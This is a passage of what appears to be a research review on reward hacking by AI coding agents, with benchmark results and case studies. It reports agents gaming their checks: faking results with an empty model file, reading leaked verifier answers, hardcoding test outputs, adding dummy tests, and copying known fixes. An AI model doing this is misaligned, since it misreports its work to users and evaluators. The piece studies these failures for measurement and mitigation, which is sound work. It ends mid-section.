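*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while an independent measure of quality improved and then fell. Models trained either way also learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Training on whole conversations didn't prevent hacking, but each reply received its own score, so the setup isn't much like that of an agent that gets one score after hours of work.

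Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the episode at two steps and changed how far ahead the reward counted. A model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step trivial. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate score and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. With this method, the model didn't learn the trick and wrote better code. Some hacks need one step to prepare for another, and ordinary RL can reward the preparation. Longer episodes leave more room for such hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't test whether the exploit rate rises with episode length in language models.

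Episode length is also difficult to study because experimenters don't fully control it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model's own behaviour determines when it stops, so length is a result of training as well as an influence on it. Qwen3-Coder-Next's average run grew from 50 to 130 turns during RL with the blocker on. Evidently, runs can get longer without more successful hacking when the exploits are closed, but this doesn't show how often the agent would have hacked if they had stayed open.

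Hacking can shorten or lengthen a run. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent learning to navigate screens found a loophole early in training, and its outputs became much shorter as its reward rose sharply. In the simulation in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), which predates language-model agents, an agent kept pushing a box around without finishing and so avoided the low rewards at the start of a new episode. Sorting runs by length alone would make hacking look like a problem of short episodes in the first case and of long ones in the second.

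## Experiments that chain tasks into longer episodes

Episode length is easier to vary after training than during it, because an experimenter can give the finished model several tasks in a row. Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, did this with the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which has four families, each with six tasks that build on one another. In the data family, for example, the agent cleans raw event logs, checks them against a specification, extracts features, trains a model, evaluates it on hidden data and tests it on corrupted data. In the other three, the agent traces a fault through a service's logs, speeds up a program, or rebuilds a dataset from scattered files.

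An agent can do each task alone or as part of a chain, in which later tasks need the files that earlier ones produced. Chains have one to seven tasks, but each family has only six, so it's unclear what the seventh is.

### Catching forged files

In a chain, an agent could save time by making up a file instead of doing the work needed to produce it. Suppose the first log task is to find when a service behaved oddly, the second is to list the requests from that period that match certain error codes, and the third is to collect the full record of each request. An agent could invent a plausible list of requests and go straight to the third task.

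The verifier checks that the listed requests fall within the right period and that each has a correct record. It also independently computes what the earlier files should contain and compares hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. An invented list in the right format has the wrong hash, so the verifier rejects it.

Agents often tried to skip or fake earlier work anyway, and this was the most common exploit in chains. In one run of a machine learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed the check that the agent could see, but a hidden recalculation exposed the fabrication.

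Unlike in ImpossibleBench, attempts like these count towards the exploit rate even if they earn nothing.

### A log task with the answers nearby

In the second log task, the agent gets a 50 MB log and has to write down the IDs of the matching requests. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, mostly to write and run a script that filters the log. In one run, o3 listed the task folder and found a subfolder called `_meta`, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. The subfolder contained one of the verifier's files, `trace_index.json`, which had the correct IDs. o3 copied them into its answer and finished in two tool calls.

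Thaman's monitor flags any read from that subfolder, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. o3 solved the task without cheating when the subfolder was removed, so it hadn't needed the shortcut.

People could disagree about how bad this behaviour is, since nobody had told o3 to stay out of the subfolder, and a person who found an index next to a huge log might use it too. Exploits that rely on leaked information like this made up 24% of the total, and skipped or faked work made up 31%. Where a model's reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. The paper's sample transcripts are reconstructions of common patterns, though, so they aren't evidence of how a model reasoned in any particular run.

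Thaman checked the monitor by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were borderline cases in which the model had only listed a folder's contents, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 7% of unflagged runs could still contain hacks, which is more than the benchmark's measured exploit rate for most models.

### Results for 13 models

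| Model | Tasks completed successfully | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% |
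| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8% and Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits. Capability can't easily explain that gap, since opening a file like `trace_index.json` takes almost no skill. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, which could easily be chance.

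The success rate mixes honest capability with hacking, because runs like o3's on the log task count as successes. The sweep also includes no models from 2026. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hacking simply follows from being good at the tasks.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero). Thaman describes V3's later training as mostly supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. R1-Zero's later training was RL applied directly to the base model.

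Comparing V3 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because V3 is not the model R1-Zero was before its RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1-Zero, V3 went through both supervised fine-tuning and RL. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, and its RL was of a different kind and played a larger part in its training. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught V3 to do what users mean, so R1-Zero might hack more partly because it didn't have that training.

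The finished R1 model did have some supervised training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a much smaller gap between it and V3. But their tasks were very different, so the smaller gap may have other causes.

Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training, but points out that R1-Zero hacked more in all four task families. The family rates are hard to reconcile with the sample size. V3's rate on the data family was 0.4%, but each model attempted only ten instances per family. Even if all six tasks in each instance counted separately, a single hack would give a rate of 1.7%.

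Other companies' models fit the same pattern. For example, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3. For Anthropic, Thaman compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) with the newer Sonnet 4.5 (0%) and treats the older model as more RL-focused. The newer model's lower rate could just as well reflect later training against hacking.

### Why the rate jumps at five tasks

Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately as chains grew to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or dipped slightly. The rise was steeper for o3 and the other models whose training focused on RL for reasoning.

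But chains of five tasks also differ from shorter ones in what the agent can check. According to Thaman, an agent can check its own work on the first four tasks, for instance by counting rows or validating a file's format. On the fifth, the result depends on something the agent can't see. The verifier evaluates the agent's model on hidden data, runs its repair script on new cases, measures its program's memory use or tries new kinds of file corruption. Only the five-task chains include a task like this, so length and verifiability change together. Comparing the fifth task done alone with the same task at the end of a chain would help separate their effects.

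Thaman thinks the loss of self-checking causes the jump. This is plausible, because an agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has less reason to prefer it to a shortcut. But it doesn't fit the performance family very well. The third and fourth tasks in that family already depend on hidden tests, so the jump should come earlier, yet Thaman reports it at five tasks in all four families.

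The experiment ran too few chains to resolve this. Each model ran five chains of each length, so its exploit rate at any one length can only be a multiple of 20%. If the 8.1% average at length five covers all 13 models, it amounts to about five chains out of 65, or one or two per family.

Even a risk that rises steadily with chain length is hard to rule out. If each task carried the same chance of a hack, a rate of 8.1% at length five would mean about 1.7% per task, which gives 6.5% at length four and 11.2% at length seven. With 65 chains of each length, the expected difference between lengths four and five is about one chain with a hack.

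Thaman built a second set of chains from very small tasks, such as validating dates or counting the functions in a program, and these provide a little more evidence. Exploit rates showed a similar trend with length but were lower, averaging 2.3% at length five. These chains have no built-in switch to hidden data at the fifth task, so a jump there would suggest that length itself matters. But Thaman doesn't give the rates at other lengths, and a gradual rise could come from accumulation alone.

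Time pressure could also affect the results. The tasks have a 15-minute limit, but it's unclear whether that applies to each task in a chain or to the whole chain. If it applies to the whole chain, agents on long chains had much less time per task.

### Harder tasks and fewer loopholes

The benchmark also has a hard version of every task, with up to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Thaman kept the available exploits the same. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard versions, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant on their own.

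Harder tasks also take longer. Successful honest runs used a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The last column below gives what each model's exploit rate would be on the hard versions if its chance of hacking per tool call stayed the same and only the number of calls changed.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, predicted from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
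| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra calls could account for nearly all of the increase in models that already hacked fairly often, but they account for much less of it in models that rarely hacked on the standard tasks, where difficulty itself may matter more. This calculation is rough because the medians aren't broken down by model and a successful hack can cut a run short. Even so, the hard versions can't be treated as a test of difficulty with length held constant.

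The hard versions may also offer slightly more to exploit. In describing a more secure environment, Thaman lists decoys among the things that agents could misuse, and the hard tasks have more of them. More hidden checks also make it harder for agents to verify their own work, a complication that also arises at the fifth task.

In the more secure environment, Thaman took four measures:

| Measure | Exploit rate |
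|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomising file names or adding markers to intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checking that the agent had carried out each task | 4.4% |
| Removing files that leak information | 4.1% |
| Protecting the verifier and its files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' rates in the main sweep, and Thaman doesn't explain why. But changing only the environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a large reduction that is about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

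Success rates hardly changed when the loopholes were closed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the models had been hacking mainly to pass tasks they couldn't do honestly, success rates should have fallen further. Either the models could usually do the work honestly, as o3 could on the log task, or many of their hacks hadn't earned any credit.

### Feedback loops without further training

Besides chaining tasks, researchers can lengthen an episode by letting a model keep revising the same piece of work in response to feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found that this could lead to reward hacking with no change to the model's weights.

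"Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement" (Pan et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored each essay and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and the cycle repeated five times. The judge came to rate the essays much higher than human readers did, and the human ratings fell in the final round. The gap was wider when both roles could see the previous three rounds instead of only one, and smaller when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5.

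The ratings from a copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier discussion stayed close to the human ratings, so the loop seems to have made the judge less reliable. An exploit rate measured over a long episode could easily mix this effect with the author becoming more inclined to hack.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found clearer evidence of a change in the agent. They gave OpenAI models tasks that offered a high reward only for cheating, such as editing a checklist to claim credit for research the model hadn't done. After each attempt, the model received its reward and reflected on how to improve, with its earlier attempts still in context. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Other models went from nearly 0% to as much as 97%, and more capable ones generally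 started cheating after fewer rounds.

Having more chances to hack can't explain the GPT-4o-mini result. The model produced no hacks in 10,000 independent attempts, so fewer than 0.4% of runs of ten such attempts should contain one. Something in the earlier attempts must have made the later ones more likely to be hacks. But the models were also told to work out how to get a higher reward, so repeated failure combined with that prompt may have mattered more than length.

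More recent models also struggle with bad feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems and let models revise their code over several rounds. All six models ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. GPT-5 tended to break its program to satisfy a wrong test and then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round when the tests were right.

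Many of these errors aren't clearly reward hacks. Most models' most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense, which could be an honest mistake. Special-casing the test is a clearer hack, and RL made it more common. Qwen3 8B did this 73 times before training and 435 times after. Adding problems with wrong tests to the training brought the number down to 15, so RL doesn't inevitably increase special-casing.

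The ten-game Wordle runs by Roth and colleagues avoid the problem of changing tasks, since every game is of the same kind and offers the same exploit. Three models found the answer file as they played, but Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setup. In a separate test, both read the answer file every time the prompt told them where it was and never when they had to look for it. More time seems to lead to more hacking only if a model uses some of it to explore.

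Hacks can also pass from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with RL until it learned to add a configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass. They then gave other models some of its programs as examples for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks 52% of the time after seeing three programs and 85% after seeing ten. Claude Opus 5 did so between 15% and 17% of the time, and GPT-5.5 less than 1%.

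In longer chains, Hu and colleagues removed the original hacker after the first exchange and had copies of a single model learn from one another's programs. The hack often persisted on tasks that the model usually failed or solved only half the time. Among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different exploit, which ends the tests early and reports success, became more common along the chain as the code gained more persuasive justifications for it. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions were easier to find and generally diluted the hacks as the chain went on.

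## Experiments with larger programs and longer searches

*SpecBench*, a benchmark that Weco AI released in May 2026, asks coding agents to write 30 complete programs. The smallest is a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. These line counts measure task horizon, not episode length.

Each task has a written specification, starter code and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as it works, and each of them checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine features, as real users would. For each finished program, Weco AI calculates what it calls the reward hacking gap:

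gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In one task, agents had to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately that JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each command, and each piece passed its tests.

To find departments with more than ten employees, a query might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the rows by department name and keep the groups with more than ten rows. In these databases, the GROUP BY code can't access the columns that the join added, so it can't find the department name and the query fails. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

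### Larger programs had larger gaps

The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. At that rate, it would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The abstract gives a figure of 28 points without naming a statistic, and probably refers to the same trend. The average gap also grew with program size, but Weco AI doesn't give a rate. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

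The trend has an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

Other things also change with size:

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
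| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

The larger programs have hardly any more visible tests than the small ones, so the tests cover much less of each program's behavior. The programming language also differs, with seven of the nine smallest tasks in Python and all of the largest in C or Go. Models may write better Python than C, in which case the trend would reflect language as well as size.

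### More drafts, more chances to hack

A SpecBench run is more like a series of drafts than one long episode. An outer program prompts a coding agent to write or revise the code, runs the visible tests and picks a draft to revise next. Weco AI tried three ways of picking the draft. One always continues from the latest draft, another keeps track of the best-scoring draft so far, and the third, a tree search called AIDE, can branch from any promising draft.

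The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. If the gaps came only from unfinished work, more drafts should have closed them. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew clearly in later steps. The largest gaps often grew as well. Keeping the best draft so far held the typical gap roughly level but did not remove it.

Picking drafts by their visible score can widen the gap between visible and held-out scores even if the agent never becomes more inclined to hack. In one AIDE run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In a later draft, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This draft looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and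 none of the held-out ones. AIDE selects drafts by visible score, so it chose the table. More drafts, like more steps in an episode, give an agent more chances to produce such a table, and the search will then submit it unless a genuine compiler scores higher.

Weco AI's earlier study of graphics-chip programs, which the company reprints with *SpecBench*, also found more hacking in longer searches. The agents spent 100 steps making each program faster. Weco AI counted a program as a hack if it ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model. The share of hacks rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

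This count probably includes legitimate speedups. If a program takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide. Only programs that run faster when timed on their own can count as hacks, so the share could also rise simply because more programs get faster as the search goes on.

### Does a gap mean that an agent hacked?

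Weco AI argues that a gap between a program's scores on the visible and held-out tests indicates reward hacking. The held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, and the reference programs pass both sets, so a program that meets the specification should have no gap. But a gap shows only that the program doesn't meet the specification. The agent might have exploited the visible tests, or it might have tried to build a working system and failed.

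An agent that fails honestly usually gets a low score, but in SpecBench it can pass every visible test with a program whose parts are badly connected. Suppose an agent takes no shortcuts and fixes its code until it passes all the visible tests, but each feature still fails in 10% of the situations where users combine it with others. If the failures are independent, the program passes a held-out test that combines three features 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so the gap between the visible and held-out scores is 27 points. With six features per test, the gap is 47 points.

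Weco AI's researchers reached a similar conclusion when they inspected the programs. They write that the isolated SQL commands were not deliberate reward hacking, and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Most of the failures they classified came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases the agent had missed.

Weco AI also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had optimised it for SpecBench. The compiler handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contains only valid programs. The company treats this as reward hacking, but people often overlook requirements that their tests don't cover, and nothing suggests that Claude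 was exploiting the omission.

Isolated features could still be considered a mild form of reward hacking, since an agent that could have connected them may not have done so because the visible tests didn't reward it. When Weco AI added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could build a connected database when the visible tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others, so the agents may not have been able to connect the features on those tasks. The SQL result is also imprecise, because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

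Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, criticises SpecBench for counting the whole gap as hacking, and offers a way to separate the two. In one example, an agent has to match six customer orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders marked complete. Three scripted agents get the same visible score and make the same true progress:

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Visible score with the manipulation undone |
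|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three orders and removed the rest from the task | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three agents have a gap of 50 points on a measure like SpecBench's, but undoing the manipulation lowers the score only for the two that hacked. The same method would work on the lookup-table compiler, because removing the table would make it lose its visible score. The SQL database has no comparable part to remove, because the whole program consists of the isolated commands.

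This method requires someone to identify the manipulation before undoing it, and Kezendirane acknowledges that the result can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Agents' written output can sometimes help tell them apart. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. In 59.3% of the 681 runs that its judges labelled as reward hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. The remaining runs are harder to interpret, since an agent can notice a shortcut without mentioning it.

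How many held-out tests a program fails is another possible clue to whether it contains a deliberate hack. In EvilGenie, the honest programs that Gabor and colleagues wrongly flagged had each failed only one held-out test. But a SpecBench program with no deliberate hack failed 65% of its held-out tests.

The cause of the gap may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to trust a passing test suite, because the gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) similarly describes the gap as a difference in test outcomes rather than a direct observation of hardcoded answers or tampering.

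### The capability and size trends

Weco AI found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out pass rates, though even the strongest models had some gap. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the held-out pass rate, which is itself a measure of capability. The finding therefore shows little more than that models with higher MMLU scores write better programs.

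Deliberate hacking could follow a different trend, because weaker models had more trouble getting features to work together, which would widen their gaps even if they never hacked. The lookup-table compiler, by contrast, came from Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, a leading coding model at the time. ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias, because it misses hacks that a weak model attempts but can't complete.

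The trend with program size has a similar problem. Weco AI attributes it to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. That would make honest work harder and the verifier worse, and either change could widen the gap without making agents more inclined to hack. The share of deliberate exploits at each program size would be more informative, but Weco AI broke its classification down only by agent and model strength.

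### Counting exploits in SWE-Marathon

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted exploits directly. Their 20 tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and they gave agents 2 to 10. They then used a language model to help check each of 1,300 runs for signs of hacking, based on what the agent's commands and code did.

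Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted an exploit in 10.2% (132 runs). The verifiers rejected all 132. These rates are lower bounds because the audit could miss hacks that left no trace.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit only if the commands themselves show its purpose, for example, if they edit the program that collects the results. Its reviewers record ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately.

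SWE-Marathon describes failures that SpecBench's gap would not distinguish. On its C compiler task, GPT-5.5 stopped trying to support some language features around step 513 and began producing handwritten outputs that matched the visible tests. On a different task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 34,212 cases in its own test run and then failed the stricter official tests. Desai and colleagues classified the first run as reward hacking and the second as poor self-checking.

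They sorted 526 failures on ten of the tasks this way. In 219, the code didn't work, and in 165, the agent ran out of time. Only 81, or 15.4%, involved reward hacking, even though any sign of cheating put a run in that category. A single model assigned the labels, so they are somewhat uncertain.

The rate of submitted exploits was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 96 of the 132 exploits, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models the benchmark included.

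### Did longer runs contain more exploits?

Desai and colleagues argue that long runs give agents more time to look for weaknesses, and report that several exploits took more than 30 steps to carry out. This makes a link between run length and exploit rates plausible, but they didn't compare rates across run lengths or task sizes.

Sorting these runs by length wouldn't establish whether longer episodes lead to more hacking, because hacking can shorten a run. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

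GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Hacking accounted for 57% of its classified failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length, because the harnesses differ in many other ways and the hacking itself may have shortened some of the runs.

Long tasks didn't always lead to hacking, either. In one task, agents have to find a good matching between two protein networks, and the verifier scores the matching directly. Runs on this task typically used about 19 million tokens, compared with a median of 7.6 million across the benchmark, yet none of its 61 classified failures involved hacking. Hacking was most common on tasks where agents have to reproduce existing software. Those tasks often have more to exploit, such as visible tests with known answers.

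*BenchShield* (2026) analysed 456 runs, of which 314 contained reward hacking, and found that exploits tended to appear in the middle of a run. This is some evidence against agents usually deciding at the start whether to hack. The timing could mean that agents hack after getting stuck, but it could also mean that they need time to find an exploit.

The timing of exploits varied widely in SWE-Marathon. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned to an exploit on the Kubernetes task after about 25 steps, when it concluded that the honest work was infeasible. It added 3,005 dummy tests to a project that needed at least 3,000 passing tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of honest work on another task before it described its exploit at step 1,505. Desai and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show what is typical. The transcripts are public, so someone could check all 179 runs with an exploit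 attempt to see whether exploits followed repeated failures or simply became more common with each step.

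## Experiments that close the loopholes

Researchers can also run the same model on the same tasks with and without an exploit available. The drop in its pass rate when the exploit is removed shows how many passes depended on it.

This design suits benchmarks like SWE-bench, whose tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent may be able to pass by copying the fix from the web or the project's Git history.

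### Cursor's study

In June 2026, Cursor published a comparison of this kind, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain first had an AI auditor read 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor didn't see which runs had passed. It found that Opus 4.8 took the fix from the web in 57% of runs and from the Git history in 9%. In 63% of the runs that passed, the model had retrieved the fix.

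Some agents worked out from the environment that a fix existed. In one task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent searched for the solution.

Cursor then closed both routes. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot until scoring, and blocked internet access except to approved sites that host software packages. The pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

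Closing the loopholes lowered Opus 4.8's pass rate by only 14 points, although it had retrieved the fix in more than half its runs. In 100 runs with the loopholes open, about 87 passed, 55 with a retrieved fix and 32 without. With the loopholes closed, 73 passed. If Opus 4.8 again solved the 32 tasks it had solved without a lookup, it also solved 41 of the other 55, or about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the answer.

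Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar proportion while repairing the benchmark. An unnamed leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. It still passed 237 of those tasks (68%) with GitHub blocked, so needing the answer can't be the only reason models look it up.

Some of the remaining passes may have disappeared because the tests were bad. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. In one, the instructions show a line that starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the original fix passes while one that follows the instructions fails. Neither Opus 4.8's 14-point gap nor Composer's 20.7-point gap is therefore a clean measure of what the model couldn't do.

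### Did stronger models gain more from the loopholes?

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The pass rate with the loopholes closed is a reasonable measure of capability here, because it mostly reflects honest work. The last column below divides the gap by the failure rate with the loopholes closed, which gives the share of those failures that open loopholes turned into passes, assuming they turned no passes into failures.

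| Model and effort | Loopholes open | Loopholes closed | Gap in points | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |

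Among the Claude models, the gap grew with capability, even though a stronger model has fewer failures that a lookup could turn into passes. Opus 4.8 would have failed 18% of the tasks without the loopholes, and using them turned half of those failures into passes.

The gap shows no such rise across the GPT models, but this comparison hardly tests the claim. With the loopholes closed, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 at this effort setting, so there was no gain in capability between them.

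Composer 2.5 is a clearer exception. It had the lowest closed-loophole score of any model and setting in Cursor's table, but a larger gap than any GPT model. Its gap on SWE-bench Pro was the largest in the study, but it also had more to gain than Opus 4.8 because it failed 46% of the tasks with the loopholes closed. The loopholes turned about 45% of those failures into passes, compared with 52% for Opus 4.8, so the larger gap doesn't mean Composer used them more.

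Across all 18 combinations of model and effort that Cursor lists, the correlation between the closed-loophole score and the gap is about 0.42. This is weak evidence for a general trend because the combinations come from only six models.

More reasoning effort didn't steadily widen the gap either:

| Effort | Opus 4.7 gap | Opus 4.8 gap | GPT-5.5 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 5.2 | Not given |
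| Medium | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| High | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Maximum | 4.3 | 9.1 | Not given |

One point represents only three tasks, and Cursor gives no error bars, so the small dips may be noise. The jump in Opus 4.8's gap above the high setting is harder to dismiss as noise. Perhaps a model at low effort looks up the fix to save work, while one at maximum effort has time to search more widely, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

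With the loopholes closed, Opus 4.8 at low effort solved 74.4% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Its gap was 5.2 points, against 0.3 for Opus 4.6. Skill at fixing bugs can't explain that difference, because the two models were similarly capable at these settings. Opus 4.8 may have been better at finding fixes online, or its training may have made it more inclined to look for them.

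Opus 4.6 may have tried to cheat often despite its tiny gap. According to an AI Engineer account of a conference talk, the company Datacurve observed attempts to recover fixes from Git history in 25% of runs by Opus 4.6 and 18% by Opus 4.7, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve also reviewed SWE-Bench Pro runs from the two Claude models and judged more than 12% of each model's runs to be cheating.

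Datacurve found that the older Claude model tried more often, while Cursor found a larger gap for the newer one. Both results could be right. Datacurve's attempt figures cover only Git history, and Opus 4.8 took most of its fixes from the web, so newer models may look in different places. Also, copying a fix doesn't widen the gap if the model could have repaired the bug anyway.

The rise from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 may not have continued. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, or 5%. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the tasks. The 5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 57%, because the repaired tasks contain fewer unfair tests that only a copied fix would pass, and the prompts may have differed.

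Jain notes that prompts also affect the size of the gaps in Cursor's study and how often models try to hack. Attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, though he gives no figures. The increase is consistent with ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 and o3 hacked far less once they had an acceptable way to give up.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a model that competes with the others. The post also recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor reported that its own model had the largest gap on Pro, a result that reflects poorly on its product.

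### When looking up a fix is a hack

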